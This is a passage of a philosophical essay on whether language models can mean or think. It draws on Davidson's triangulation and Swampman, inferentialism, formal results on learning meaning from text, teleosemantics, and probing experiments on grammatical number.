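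Ludwig replies that we still have to decide which of the lionesses' movements count as alike, and that we do this by relying on what strikes us as similar. This is a sensible way to interpret other people, who mostly notice what we notice. But it is a poor basis for Davidson's argument, which was supposed to start from facts that don't involve anybody's mind. It is also risky to use on a machine, which may not sort things as we do.

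The second line may not have to come from a second creature, either. Somebody alone in a hut can see the rain through the window and hear it on the roof. The rain is the common cause of what she sees and hears, and it is outside her eyes and ears, so two senses seem to locate the cause about as well as two people would. An instrument that combined a rain gauge with a microphone could do the same. If so, this part of the argument gives us a reason to want a system to have several independent routes to the same object, but not yet a reason to want it to interact with another creature.

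### The idea of being wrong

Locating the cause of a response doesn't make the response correct or incorrect. Davidson points out that all the sunflowers in a field turn toward the sun, but they have no concepts and so can't misapply any. A creature that treats a fake cow like a real one raises the disjunction problem again, and belonging to a group doesn't by itself solve it. If everyone else stops saying "cow" when the fake appears and one individual keeps saying it, we can still describe this as a difference in dispositions rather than a mistake. Davidson says only that the group makes error possible.

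He thinks the difference has to be available to the creatures themselves. Suppose one of them says "cow" when there are cows about, and the other says "vache". Each can see the other and the cows, so each comes to connect the other's sound with cows. If the first then says "cow" when the second sees only a plywood cut-out, the second can notice that this doesn't fit the first's usual pattern.

Davidson holds that interaction over shared objects isn't enough for thought. Some primates have different alarm calls for eagles, snakes and lions, and others in the group take the right kind of cover without having seen the predator. An African bird leads people to beehives and corrects their course along the way. Davidson denies that the bird has any beliefs or intentions, because nothing it does suggests that it has the idea of a belief being false. He says that thought also requires linguistic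 communication. The two speakers needn't speak the same language. One could speak Sherpa and the other English, provided that each understood the other.

Davidson admits that this answer is "not very helpful", because whoever has language already has thought, and thought is what he set out to explain. He doesn't expect anyone to do better, since he believes we can't explain thought in terms that don't presuppose it. An engineer therefore can't use his answer to determine whether a given machine thinks.

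He does, however, describe how having the idea of error shows in behaviour. A child who says "That's a table" whenever adults would say it may only have picked up a habit. Correcting or punishing her doesn't guarantee more, because fear of punishment can teach her only that people dislike her answer. She has mastered the word when she understands that "That's a table" can be false even when she has said it. One sign of this is that she is willing to change her mind because the new answer fits better with what she has since observed, and not because other people disagree with her.

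This sign seems to be available to someone who is alone. Ludwig imagines seeing what he takes to be a man on a hillside, then walking closer and finding a small, withered tree. He believes that men don't turn into trees and that two objects can't be in the same place, so he has to give up a belief, and he concludes that there was never a man there. His later view of the hillside played the role that Davidson gave to another person.

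Davidson could reply that Ludwig has described somebody who already has beliefs, when the question was how anyone comes to have them. But this doesn't favour his account over Ludwig's, because the two speakers in Davidson's complete triangle already have beliefs too. Ludwig also asks why actual conversation should be necessary, when having a concept usually means being able to apply it if the occasion arises. Somebody who could talk to others, but never had, might meet that standard.

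The charge of circularity is most serious where Davidson claims that we can recognise another point of view only by talking to its owner. We often explain what animals do by their points of view. If a dog barks up the wrong tree, we say it thinks the squirrel is up there, and Ludwig sees no better way to explain or predict what it does. Davidson would deny that the dog literally thinks this, but his reason is that thought requires language, which is what the argument was meant to prove. A safer conclusion is that the idea of being wrong requires a second view of the same thing. Another person is a very good source of one, but going back for a closer look may be enough.

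### What Turing's interrogator can't see

In "Turing's Test", a 1990 essay collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson considers what this view means for computers. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that we stop asking whether machines can think and test whether one can pass for a person. In his test, an interrogator types questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Davidson remarks that even a pebble would get a score, and perhaps not a bad one, since the interrogator might mistake its silence for bad temper. He therefore changes the test so that the interrogator questions a single object and has to decide whether it is thinking.

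Suppose a machine answers an interrogator in good English and seems to know a lot about the world. Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that somebody's thought must be responsible. But the thought may be that of a programmer who knew what the words stood for and gave the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. In that case, the interrogator is right to treat the answers as meaningful English, but the machine doesn't mean anything by them.

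Davidson writes that Turing's test fails "because it does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". This is almost the opposite of the common complaint that Turing looked only at outward behaviour. The interrogator sees the words that go in and come out, but not what the machine does when a dog walks past. Davidson would put the machine in view, so that the interrogator can watch how its answers depend on things they can both perceive.

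According to Davidson, reading the program wouldn't help the interrogator. A program specifies which symbols to produce in response to other symbols, so it can explain why the machine prints "dog" without settling whether "dog" is about dogs. This objection doesn't apply to all internal evidence, because researchers who compare a model's activations with the facts are also looking at the world.

The machine must also do more than respond to dogs now. An engineer could fit a computer with sensors and program it to print "That's a dog" when a dog is in range, but Davidson denies that this would show that it knows anything about dogs. He imagines a person who learned the word "dog" from creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't, which he calls cogs. When this person meets a real dog and says "dog", he is making a mistake, because his word applies to cogs. His present responses are the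 same as ours, so the difference in meaning must come from his past.

Davidson thinks a thinker could be made of any material that works in the right way. If his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still consider the friend a person and conclude that people can be made of silicon. He would accept even reconstituted orange juice if it could work in the same way. Bodies matter only because the interpreter and the thing being interpreted have to respond to many of the same things and be able to see each other doing so. He also treats the ability to think as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child.

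In a companion essay, "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson considers a computer that can give the departure time of Alitalia Flight 19 from Turin to London. He denies that it knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He argues that a belief can exist only among a great many others. The example is now dated, because a current language model can explain all these things and work out whether a passenger will make a connection at Heathrow. If models still fall short of Davidson's standard, a lack of related sentences isn't the reason.

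### Thinking without the right causes

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that some thoughts require causal contact with their objects, but denies that thinking in general does. He imagines Robo-John, who behaves exactly like an ordinary man called John but was formed by chance in a sandstorm. Robo-John has no connection to Plato, so he isn't referring to Plato when he says "Plato was wise", but it doesn't follow that he isn't thinking.

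Kuczynski supports this with the example of a brain kept alive in a vat. It can't think about Socrates, but it can surely dream, and it could be as good at mathematics as anyone. He thinks it could even have the concept of a leg, because having that concept means knowing what legs do, not having come across one. It could then have thoughts such as "there is a four-legged creature chasing another", which don't depend on any particular creature.

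If he is right, a lack of contact with the world would affect only some of a text-only model's outputs. "Plato was wise" might not be about Plato, while "there is no largest prime number" might still be true in the ordinary way. That result would be odd for a theory of meaning in conversation, but not absurd.

The brain in the vat is a weak guide to machines, however. We are confident that it thinks because it is just like brains that do, and probably also because we imagine it having experiences. A language model is not a duplicate of any known thinker. Kuczynski leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks, and says only that a lack of causal connections wouldn't stop it from thinking. Davidson could also ask him what makes the brain's concept of a leg a concept of legs. Knowing what legs do seems to involve further concepts, such as those of walking and of bodies, and Davidson would ask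 the same question about each of them.

### Swampman and the need for a past

Robo-John resembles Swampman, which Davidson introduced in 1987. In that thought experiment, lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical duplicate. The duplicate goes to Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and seems to write articles on radical interpretation. In a passage that Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds* (2014), Davidson says the duplicate "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". He doesn't see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

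This is hard to reconcile with Davidson's account of interpretation. A radical interpreter works from what a subject is disposed to say and do in various circumstances, and Swampman has all of Davidson's dispositions. He would say "It's raining" when it rained, and take it back if somebody showed him that the water came from a garden hose. An interpreter who met him would conclude that he spoke English, and by her method she would be right. Ludwig makes the general point that we check which concepts somebody has by looking at what he can do with them, not at how he acquired them.

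One way out is to treat the past as evidence. "Turing's Test" partly supports this reading, since Davidson says there that we can usually infer a person's history from a little present observation, but have no basis for doing so with a computer. On this reading, an interrogator who somehow learned all of a machine's dispositions wouldn't need its history as well, and Swampman would speak English. The other way out is to treat the past as part of what meaning is. Davidson clearly chooses this in "Representation and Interpretation", where he writes that "thoughts require a history". The interpreter's method is then incomplete unless she knows her subject's history.

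Even on the stricter view, Swampman should lack thought and meaning only temporarily. After a month of encountering rain and dogs and having conversations, he would have a history with all three. Davidson concedes that it is unclear exactly what kind of history is needed for which thoughts, and in some cases he requires little. He says that you don't know a person you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with, which implies that exchanging letters can be enough. This helps the case for chatbots, which deal with people largely through correspondence.

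### Four kinds of system

Davidson sets four requirements: the system and someone else must respond to the same things, they must respond to each other, the system must be able to treat its own answers as mistaken, and it must have learned from interacting with the world. The table shows whether four kinds of system meet them.

| System | Shared causes | Mutual response | Correction | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
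| Text-only model during pretraining | Only texts | None, since nobody answers it | A penalty for departing from the text | Contact with things through what people wrote |
| Text-only chatbot whose users correct it | The words on the screen | Yes | Yes, though it may only be agreeing | The same, plus any conversations that developers use in training |
| Model with a camera | Things in view | Only if somebody discusses them with it | Possible by looking again | Pictures of things, if it trained on them |
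| Agent that acts and sees the results | Files, web pages or physical objects | Yes, if it works with people | Possible by testing its own answer | Results of its actions, if training or a saved memory keeps them |

Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* ("Language, Thought and Turing"), applies Davidson's objection to language models that learn only from text. She claims that we can't tell whether these models think until we can observe a model and a person together in a shared world.

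But even a text-only chatbot shares text with its users. If a user pastes in a poem, both of them can respond to the poem and to what the other says about it. If the chatbot says the poem has thirteen lines, the user can object that it has fourteen, and the chatbot can count again. By Davidson's standards, the chatbot is in a much better position to mean something by "line" or "comma" than by "dog".

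Pretraining involves nothing like this exchange. It rewards the model for matching what people have written, and Davidson thought that conforming to others could never amount to grasping a mistake. Corrections from users can also produce only conformity. If a user wrongly tells a chatbot that the poem has twelve lines and it apologises and agrees, it is behaving like the child who only wants to avoid disapproval.

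Giving a model a camera makes it possible to tell whether it responds only to the user or also to the object they are discussing. Suppose the model describes a mug on the table as red, and the user says it is blue. If the model simply agrees, it has shown only that it responds to the user. But suppose it says that the mug still looks red but the lamp may be affecting the colour, asks the user to move the mug to the window, and changes its answer after seeing it there. The model has then responded to both the user and the mug, and has used what it sees to settle the disagreement. Davidson looked for this sign in the child.

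Agents can interact with people over shared objects without anybody moving things for them. A programmer and an agent might look at a program that crashes. The agent says the fault is in how the program handles dates, and the programmer thinks it's the time zone. The agent changes the time zone, runs the program again and reports that it still crashes, so the time zone wasn't the cause. Both are responding to the same file and to each other. Davidson's argument seems to require only a public object that both parties can respond to, and a file on a shared screen is public enough.

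A follower of Davidson might object that the agent is merely disposed to print sentences that look like corrections. But Davidson offers no test that a person would pass and such an agent would fail, apart from the person's history. The agent has a history too, if its training involved running programs and learning from the results.

### Experiments on naming and repair

Researchers have tested several of these requirements separately, though mostly with models that are now old. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents picked a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a shared list. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't, and each was then shown the other's choice. Each agent had a record of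 only its own recent rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. Whole groups nevertheless settled on one name. They settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no initial preference.

This is good evidence that the agents responded to each other. The points also provide a sort of correction, but only for failing to match a partner. However, the game contains no object for the name to refer to. The agents agreed on a letter much as drivers agree on a side of the road, so their convention could be stable without the letter meaning anything. The learning was also temporary, because it depended on the record of recent rounds in each agent's prompt and the weights didn't change. An agent restarted without that record would have lost the convention.

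*Reference games* supply the missing object. A speaker repeatedly describes pictures from the same set so that a listener can pick each one out. People quickly shorten their descriptions, so "the one that looks like somebody ice skating" may become "the skater". Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tried this with models that could process images. Some could follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions, but they didn't shorten their own unless heavily prompted to do so.

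The game tests shared causes and mutual response together, and the result was mixed. A model that can follow "the skater" has connected a new label with a picture because of what its partner said earlier. The long descriptions shouldn't count heavily against a model, because a speaker can still refer to a picture with a long description. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), Hua, Wang and Artzi trained models on examples of speakers forming such conventions, and the models became better at forming them. The training changed the models' weights, so their readiness to form conventions carried over to new conversations, though a particular label agreed with one partner would not.

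Repairing a misunderstanding is closer to what Davidson meant by recognising an error. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and Neville (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks, either with complete instructions at once or with a simulated user revealing them bit by bit. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to guess the missing details early and then rely too heavily on those guesses when more information arrived.

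That is a failure to do what Ludwig did on the hillside, and it counts against the claim that those models handled correction well. But they still recovered on many tasks despite the 39 per cent drop, and people also cling to first guesses. The experiment involved no objects except the text, and it didn't test whether anything a model learned would outlast the conversation.

A listener can also prevent a misunderstanding by asking a question. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh et al., 2025) compared conversations between people with conversations between people and models. The models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification, and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. These figures suggest that the models contributed much less than their share to mutual response. This may be because developers had trained them to answer straight away,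 so the figures are better evidence of what the models usually did than of what they could do. The study also can't show whether a model would remember the answer to its question the next day, because it used existing conversations.

Whether such learning has to last depends on the word. A person who can no longer form new memories still means dogs by "dog", because she learned the word before her illness. A model trained on photographs of dogs also has earlier learning to draw on, which stays in its weights when a conversation ends. But the label "the skater" comes only from the game in which the two players agreed on it, so a model that keeps no record of the game can't go on using it for that picture.

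## The view that meaning is a word's role in inference

On one family of theories, a word of any kind gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in. This includes words like "justice" and "unless", which have meanings even though two people can't look together at what they stand for, as they can with a dog. Somebody who learns that it is raining can conclude that the streets are wet and that an umbrella would help. *Elenchus* (2026), a paper on turning an expert's arguments into a database, treats links to "wet", "clouds" and "umbrella" as part of the meaning of "rain". "Zorp" has no such links, and the machine that prints it draws no conclusions from it, so on this view "zorp" means little or nothing, however closely it covaries with rain.

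### Roles and commitments

According to *conceptual role semantics*, the meaning of a word or thought is its *conceptual role*, or place in a network of inferences. The philosopher Ned Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, starts with all of a thought's causes and effects, including the effects it would have had in other circumstances. He then excludes those that have nothing to do with meaning. Happy thoughts may strengthen the immune system, for example, but that isn't part of their content. It is hard, however, to decide which causes and effects count without already knowing what the thought means.

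The theory works best for logical words. On a common version, "and" means what it does because of two rules: we may infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and either one from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye suppose for the sake of argument that this is right and that models' inputs and outputs fit the rules. They note that some theorists let A and B stand for any grammatical sentences, in which case following the rules is enough for a model's "and" to have meaning. But if A and B must already mean something, "and" has no meaning in a model's outputs until the other words do.

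Wilfrid Sellars extended the idea beyond logic. As Arai and Tsugawa explain in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), he thought that "This is an apple, so it is a fruit" was a good inference without the extra premise that all apples are fruit. Robert Brandom turned this into a theory about obligations, usually called *inferentialism*. Somebody who asserts that an apple is green commits herself to its being coloured, rules out its being red, and must give a reason if asked. Speakers also keep track of one another's commitments, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*. Block thinks a word's role depends on the inferences people do or would make, while Brandom thinks it depends on the inferences they ought to make. On his view, a speaker is therefore answerable for a consequence even if she never notices it.

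### Learning roles from text

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use conceptual roles to answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They deny that meaning is mainly a matter of referring to things. We understand "justice" and "wit" although nobody can point to either, and we understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine could exist. The same problem arises even for "postage stamp". A country could have stamps made of glass, or stamps bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a dab of scent. We recognise these as stamps although we never considered them when we learned the word. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the word's meaning depends on how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery.

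They think a model can learn such relations because people's concepts helped to produce the text. A learner may work back from the text to the concepts, much as one can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour space, or which colours are close to which.

Similarity between words' activations is weak evidence of inference, however. "Hot" and "cold" appear in much the same sentences, so a model may give them similar activations, but "The soup is hot" rules out "The soup is cold". Piantadosi and Hill also point to models that solve quantitative reasoning problems, which is more relevant evidence because the conclusion has to follow from the premises.

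They accept that a text-only model can miss part of a word's meaning. On their view, reference is one optional part of a word's role, and the octopus lacks the part of "coconut" that concerns what coconuts look like. They compare this with "water", which meant something before anyone knew about H₂O and gained further connections afterwards.

### What text can teach in principle

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out mathematically how much a learner could gain from unit tests in code, which Bender and Koller had conceded might help. A programmer who writes "assert x == 3" presumably expects x to equal 3. Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner that can query any number of times whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. This favours the learner, because real code contains only the checks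 that programmers happened to write.

If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can succeed. To represent "2+6", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, and uses that string's position in the order. Any other expression with the value 8 gets the same position, so the learner can tell which expressions are equal without learning what 8 is.

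The learner can fail if values depend on context. Suppose a program prints whether n is less than M, where n is a number written in the program and M is a hidden constant that may be infinite. The learner has to work out when the expression "n < M" is equivalent to "True". It checks n = 1, n = 50 and n = 1,000, and finds the two expressions equivalent each time. M could still be 1,001 or infinite, and the learner will be wrong about some programs if it guesses. Checking a larger n leaves the same uncertainty about the numbers above it, so no finite number of checks is enough.

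This proof is less damaging to language models than it sounds. A person who saw only the same checks couldn't find M either, because the evidence is incomplete. The proof also requires a learner to be right in every one of infinitely many cases. If n never exceeds a million, about 20 well-chosen checks are enough to find M. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder.

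Some experimental evidence supports the importance of context. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained models on expressions from an artificial logical language. The models learned to evaluate and compare expressions whose values didn't depend on context, but did much worse when the researchers made the values depend on context and changed nothing else.

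Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, obtained a more hopeful result about *entailment*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. Their simplest proof concerns speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Imagine 1,000 such people who have each just written "I have two cats", and who each believe 100 sentences. On average, 10 of them will write "I have two cats" again and 10 will write "I have a cat", since all of them believe both. If only 300 have a dog, about 3 will write "I have a dog". In general, x entails y if and only if

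p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y.

Real people don't choose sentences at random. The main theorem therefore assumes speakers who follow a version of Grice's principles, balancing how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of producing it. Such speakers have no reason to say what the listener can already conclude. For them, the test is whether

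p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. The right-hand side compares repeating y with stopping after it, so it measures how often these speakers add y when it is useless. If one text repeats "I have a cat" for every 1,000 that stop after saying it once, the ratio is 0.001. If "I have a cat" follows "I have two cats" at the same rate, it is equally useless there, which suggests that "I have two cats" entails it.

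The theorem assumes that the model gives all these probabilities exactly. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counting sentences would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 trained on, to test pairs of four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ to test pairs of ten-word sentences. A model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but ordinary training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate, because people seldom write the same sentence twice in a row. In a toy language with seven expressions and three possible situations, the researchers could use simple models to tell entailed pairs from others better than chance.

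### What happened with real text

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to 12 models, the newest from the Llama-2 family. They used sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. They also reported, as a correction to the 2022 theorem, that the equation can hold for some rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

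The models' probabilities predicted entailment well above chance, but in the wrong direction, with entailed sentences more likely to follow than the theory allowed. The researchers then looked at books, news, reviews and other text and found that people regularly state what their earlier sentences already entail. After checking by hand, they counted between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences as following from the five before them, whereas the idealised speakers would produce such sentences at most about 0.001 per cent of the time. Some of the human examples were repetitions, such as a reviewer who complained of a lemon in his beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon." Others were summaries or the conclusions of arguments.

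A link between probability and entailment in either direction could be useful to a model, but finding the direction from labelled examples is less impressive than predicting it. The main result could also arise simply because entailed sentences tend to share a topic with the sentence before them. The more controlled examples partly rule this out. For example, "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", though both continuations repeat a name. The reversed test also worked on sentences like these, but the original direction worked better for "and" and "or". So the models were sensitive to some entailments, but the experiment doesn't show that they used them to reason.

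A later paper, *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026), concerns what speakers intend to convey rather than relations between sentences. It argues that the distribution of text limits what any system can infer about those intentions from text alone. It notes that human ratings add "a signal about communicative success that raw corpora do not contain".

### Apples, cows and holism

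If a word's meaning is its role in inference, it is hard to keep that meaning from depending on every other word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* explains that the inferences a person accepts with one word depend on what she means by the other words in them, so the dependence soon spreads to the whole language. Learning anything new would then change what all her words mean. Two versions of a chatbot could then never disagree about whether it will rain, because they would mean different things by "rain".

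Arai and Tsugawa unintentionally provide an example. They suggest that if we replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout a model's training data, the model would come to believe the new sentence. But if every inference helps to fix meaning, perhaps "apple" would then mean something else in the model's outputs, and the new sentence would be true. This is the same disjunction problem that arises for causes, applied to inferences.

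Fodor and Ernest Lepore used a similar example against role theories in 1991. People who learn that an animal is a brown cow may infer that it is dangerous, but this inference depends on facts about brown cows and doesn't follow from the meanings of "brown" and "cow". Arai and Tsugawa reply that models learn "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, and that W. V. Quine had already cast doubt on any sharp distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. They may be right, but without some such distinction it is unclear when a model has a false belief about cows and when it means something different by "cow".

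One option is to let only a few inferences fix a word's meaning. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* gives the example of defining "chase" as "try to catch", a definition that people with very different theories of the world could share. Another option is to accept that sameness of meaning comes in degrees, as Piantadosi and Hill's comparison with "water" suggests. The model that infers apples are rainbow-coloured would still infer that they grow on trees and contain seeds, so its "apple" would be close enough in meaning to ours for us to say the model is wrong about their colour.

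### From roles to truth conditions

The 2022 theorem also shows that perfect knowledge of entailment would not settle what words refer to. The test would recover the same entailments from English and English\*, since their texts have the same statistics. "I have two cats" would entail "I have a cat" in both languages, although the sentences would be about cats only in English. Whether a richer set of inferential roles could fix reference is a separate dispute.

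Block has defended a *two-factor* theory, on which a word's meaning is partly its role inside the head and partly its relation to the world. This gives up the claim that inference alone is enough for meaning. Brandom instead explains truth in terms of inference and commitment. Someone who calls a sentence true endorses it, and so takes on the same commitment as whoever said it.

Most role theorists have never relied on links between words alone. According to Millière and Buckner, Block's original version required roles that connect what a system senses with what it does. Havlík likewise holds, in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), that even inferentialism needs some interaction with the world. Seeing a cat should lead a speaker to say "There's a cat", and accepting "The stove is on fire" should lead them to act. A text-only model has neither connection, so Arai and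 Tsugawa match it with *hyper-inferentialism*, which excludes perception and which Brandom rejects. A model that takes input from a camera and calls the fire brigade comes much closer to what Block and Brandom had in mind.

### Following an inference and being bound by it

Even a model with all the right connections may only behave *as if* it had commitments. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that chatbots' outputs prompt people to keep score of commitments, but that chatbots keep no score themselves. This is doubtful as a description of behaviour, because a chatbot can record a commitment and notice a conflict with it. For example, if a user says she is vegetarian and later asks for a paella recipe with chorizo, a chatbot can remind her of what she said and ask whether she has changed her mind.

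The stronger objection is that nobody can hold the chatbot responsible. In 2024 Gubelmann argued that training on human feedback makes models take part in linguistic norms, and Arai and Tsugawa treat bad ratings as sanctions of the kind Brandom describes. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that a model doesn't understand a rating as a reason and can't consider whether to accept it. Ratings also enforce answers that raters like, even if they are false, whereas Brandom insisted on distinguishing what people do from what is correct. Training on checkable tasks avoids this problem, since a program that crashes has failed even if raters like it. But training adjusts the weights whether or not the model understands why the program crashed.

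Making bad inferences wouldn't disqualify a model. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses Paul Boghossian's view that to infer something is to *take* one's beliefs to support it, and points out that people can do this badly. Somebody who reasons from a poor premise is still reasoning, just as somebody who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing it. Whether a model is inferring depends on whether it reaches its conclusion because of the premise.

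*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* sets a much stricter requirement by claiming that commitments presuppose conscious agency. If so, no test of inference could show that a model's words have meaning. Anyone who accepts this claim needs a separate argument that being answerable for a commitment requires consciousness, because the inferences themselves don't show that it does.

### Tests of inference

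On Block's version, tests should use unfamiliar premises, because a word's role includes what *would* follow in other circumstances. An experimenter could tell a model about a country where people pay for a "flimp", a scent mark they put on a letter before posting it, and then ask what may happen if rain washes the scent off. A model that has grasped the role should say that the post office may treat the letter as unpaid. If the experimenter adds that the post office also records every payment online, the answer should change. Proofs would also count, because each step has to follow from earlier ones.

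Internal evidence could show whether the model used the premise. Switching an internal state from "paid" to "unpaid" should change all the model's conclusions about delivery, refunds and fines, but not those about the letter's contents. By this standard, the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome only partly succeeded.

For Brandom, the experimenter should also challenge what the model says. Suppose it states that a parcel weighs 900 grams and works out the postage and delivery date from that. If she then shows it that the scales were faulty, it should withdraw the weight and the postage, and keep the delivery date only if it can give a reason that doesn't depend on the weight. It is harder to say whether anybody remains bound by the answer after the conversation ends. If the model tells the next customer that the same parcel has a different weight, Brandom's followers have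 to decide whether one speaker has contradicted itself or two speakers have disagreed.

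## The view that content comes from a learned function of tracking the world

For Brandom, speakers can be wrong because people hold one another to account. A heart can fail without anyone holding it to account. It fails if it stops pumping blood, but not if it merely stops making a thumping noise, although hearts reliably do both. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood, unlike making noise, kept their ancestors alive.

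*Teleosemantics*, which Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have developed in different versions, applies this idea to content. A state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it has that function because selection or learning kept it for tracking that thing. Suppose that some activity in the brains of ancestral frogs tended to occur when flies were near, which helped the frogs to catch flies and leave more offspring. The same activity in a frog today then has the function of tracking flies. If a passing pellet triggers it, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as a fly. Pellets may cause the activity just as reliably as flies do, but responding to pellets did not help ancestral frogs to feed. Teleosemantics therefore answers the disjunction problem by excluding pellets from what the activity represents.

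The versions differ over which part of the history matters. Millikan looks at what the frog needed when it used the signal, which was food. Neander looks at what the frog's visual system responds to, which is anything small, dark and moving, and the pellet is all three. Nicholas Shea extends the account from evolution to learning. On his theory, a state represents something if it stands in a relation to that thing that a system can exploit, and the system's internal processes use that relation to perform a task.

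The "zorp" machine could get a function in the same way. Suppose the engineer built 50 printers with different settings, left them on the roof for a month, and scrapped all except the one whose printouts best matched the rain. That printer has the function of tracking rain, so its 3 dry-day printouts were false, and it failed to perform its function on the 2 rainy days without a printout. Suppose another engineer picked an identical printer by dripping water on the sensors in a cellar, so that its function is to track water on the sensor. If it gave the same results on the roof because dew caused the 3 printouts and a leaf kept the sensor dry on the 2 rainy days, it made no errors.

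Neander's approach gives a less tidy result even for the first printer. If dew wets a working sensor, the sensor responds to water as it always did, and the fault lies in the surroundings. Teleosemantics therefore makes the dry-day printouts false only on versions where content depends on what made detection useful, not just on what the mechanism detects.

### Three conditions for a language model

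Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas that many of these philosophers share into something researchers can test. She divides a model into an earlier part, which computes activations from the input, and a later part, which computes the output from those activations. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions:

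1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory rather than a full definition. She includes the misrepresentation condition because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. For example, a model might wrongly classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and one explanation might be that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation requires a state that can be wrong about parts of speech. On her account, a state is wrong if it leads the rest of the model to treat the input as having a property it lacks. Following Shea, she takes the standard of correctness from a task that selection or learning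 has stabilised.

Carrying information is the easiest condition to meet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind? (2024)* points out that if representing the world only required carrying information about it, nothing in particular would stop language models from doing so. But a probe can find information that is of no use to the system. Baker and colleagues give the example of the signals leaving the retina, which contain information about which object a person is looking at, though the brain has to do a lot of processing to extract it. A powerful enough probe might do that processing itself. Correlations can also arise by chance, and Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows with model size.

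### Testing a state for "plural"

Grammatical number is a good property to test because the correct verb is easy to identify. An experimenter could take 1,000 sentence openings like "The key to the cabinets", where the subject is singular but the noun nearest the verb is plural. A competent model should prefer "is" to "are".

She first trains a probe on the activations at the last word before the verb. A simple probe computes a score from an activation a,

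score = w · a + b,

and reads "plural" if the score is positive and "singular" if it is negative. Training the probe means finding a list of numbers w and a number b that sort the examples correctly. The examples must include many in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, or the probe may learn to read the number of the wrong noun.

Next she alters the activation to see whether the model uses the information. To reverse the probe's reading while changing as little else as possible, she replaces a with

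a′ = a − 2(w · a + b)w / |w|²,

which has the same score as a but with the opposite sign. If the model still chooses the same verb, it probably wasn't using what the probe found. The experiment by Lasri and colleagues, in which erasing information about number impaired the choice of verb, is evidence that a model can meet this condition.

To test for misrepresentation, she needs the model's own mistakes. Suppose it wrongly chooses "are" in 80 of the 1,000 sentences, and the probe reads "plural" in 70 of those 80 but in only 30 of the other 920. The model chooses the wrong verb in 70 per cent of the sentences where the probe reads "plural", and in about 1 per cent (10 of 900) of those where it reads "singular". She switches the state to "singular" in the 70 sentences. If this makes the model choose "is" in 63 of them, while changes of the same size in random directions correct only 4, the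 wrong state was probably causing the wrong verbs. The 10 errors with a "singular" reading must have some other cause.

Someone could still object that the state's function is to track whether a plural noun is nearby, in which case it was correct about "cabinets" all 70 times. A defender of teleosemantics would point to the training text. Writers usually make the verb agree with the subject even when another noun comes between them, so tracking the subject would have reduced the model's penalty more than tracking the nearest noun.

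This reply isn't always available. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. The models still chose the right verbs when many words separated the two. If the subject was always the nearest noun in training, the penalty could not have favoured tracking the subject over tracking the nearest noun. Either the relevant states in those models have no definite function, or their function depends partly on how the models handle new sentences and not only on what training rewarded.

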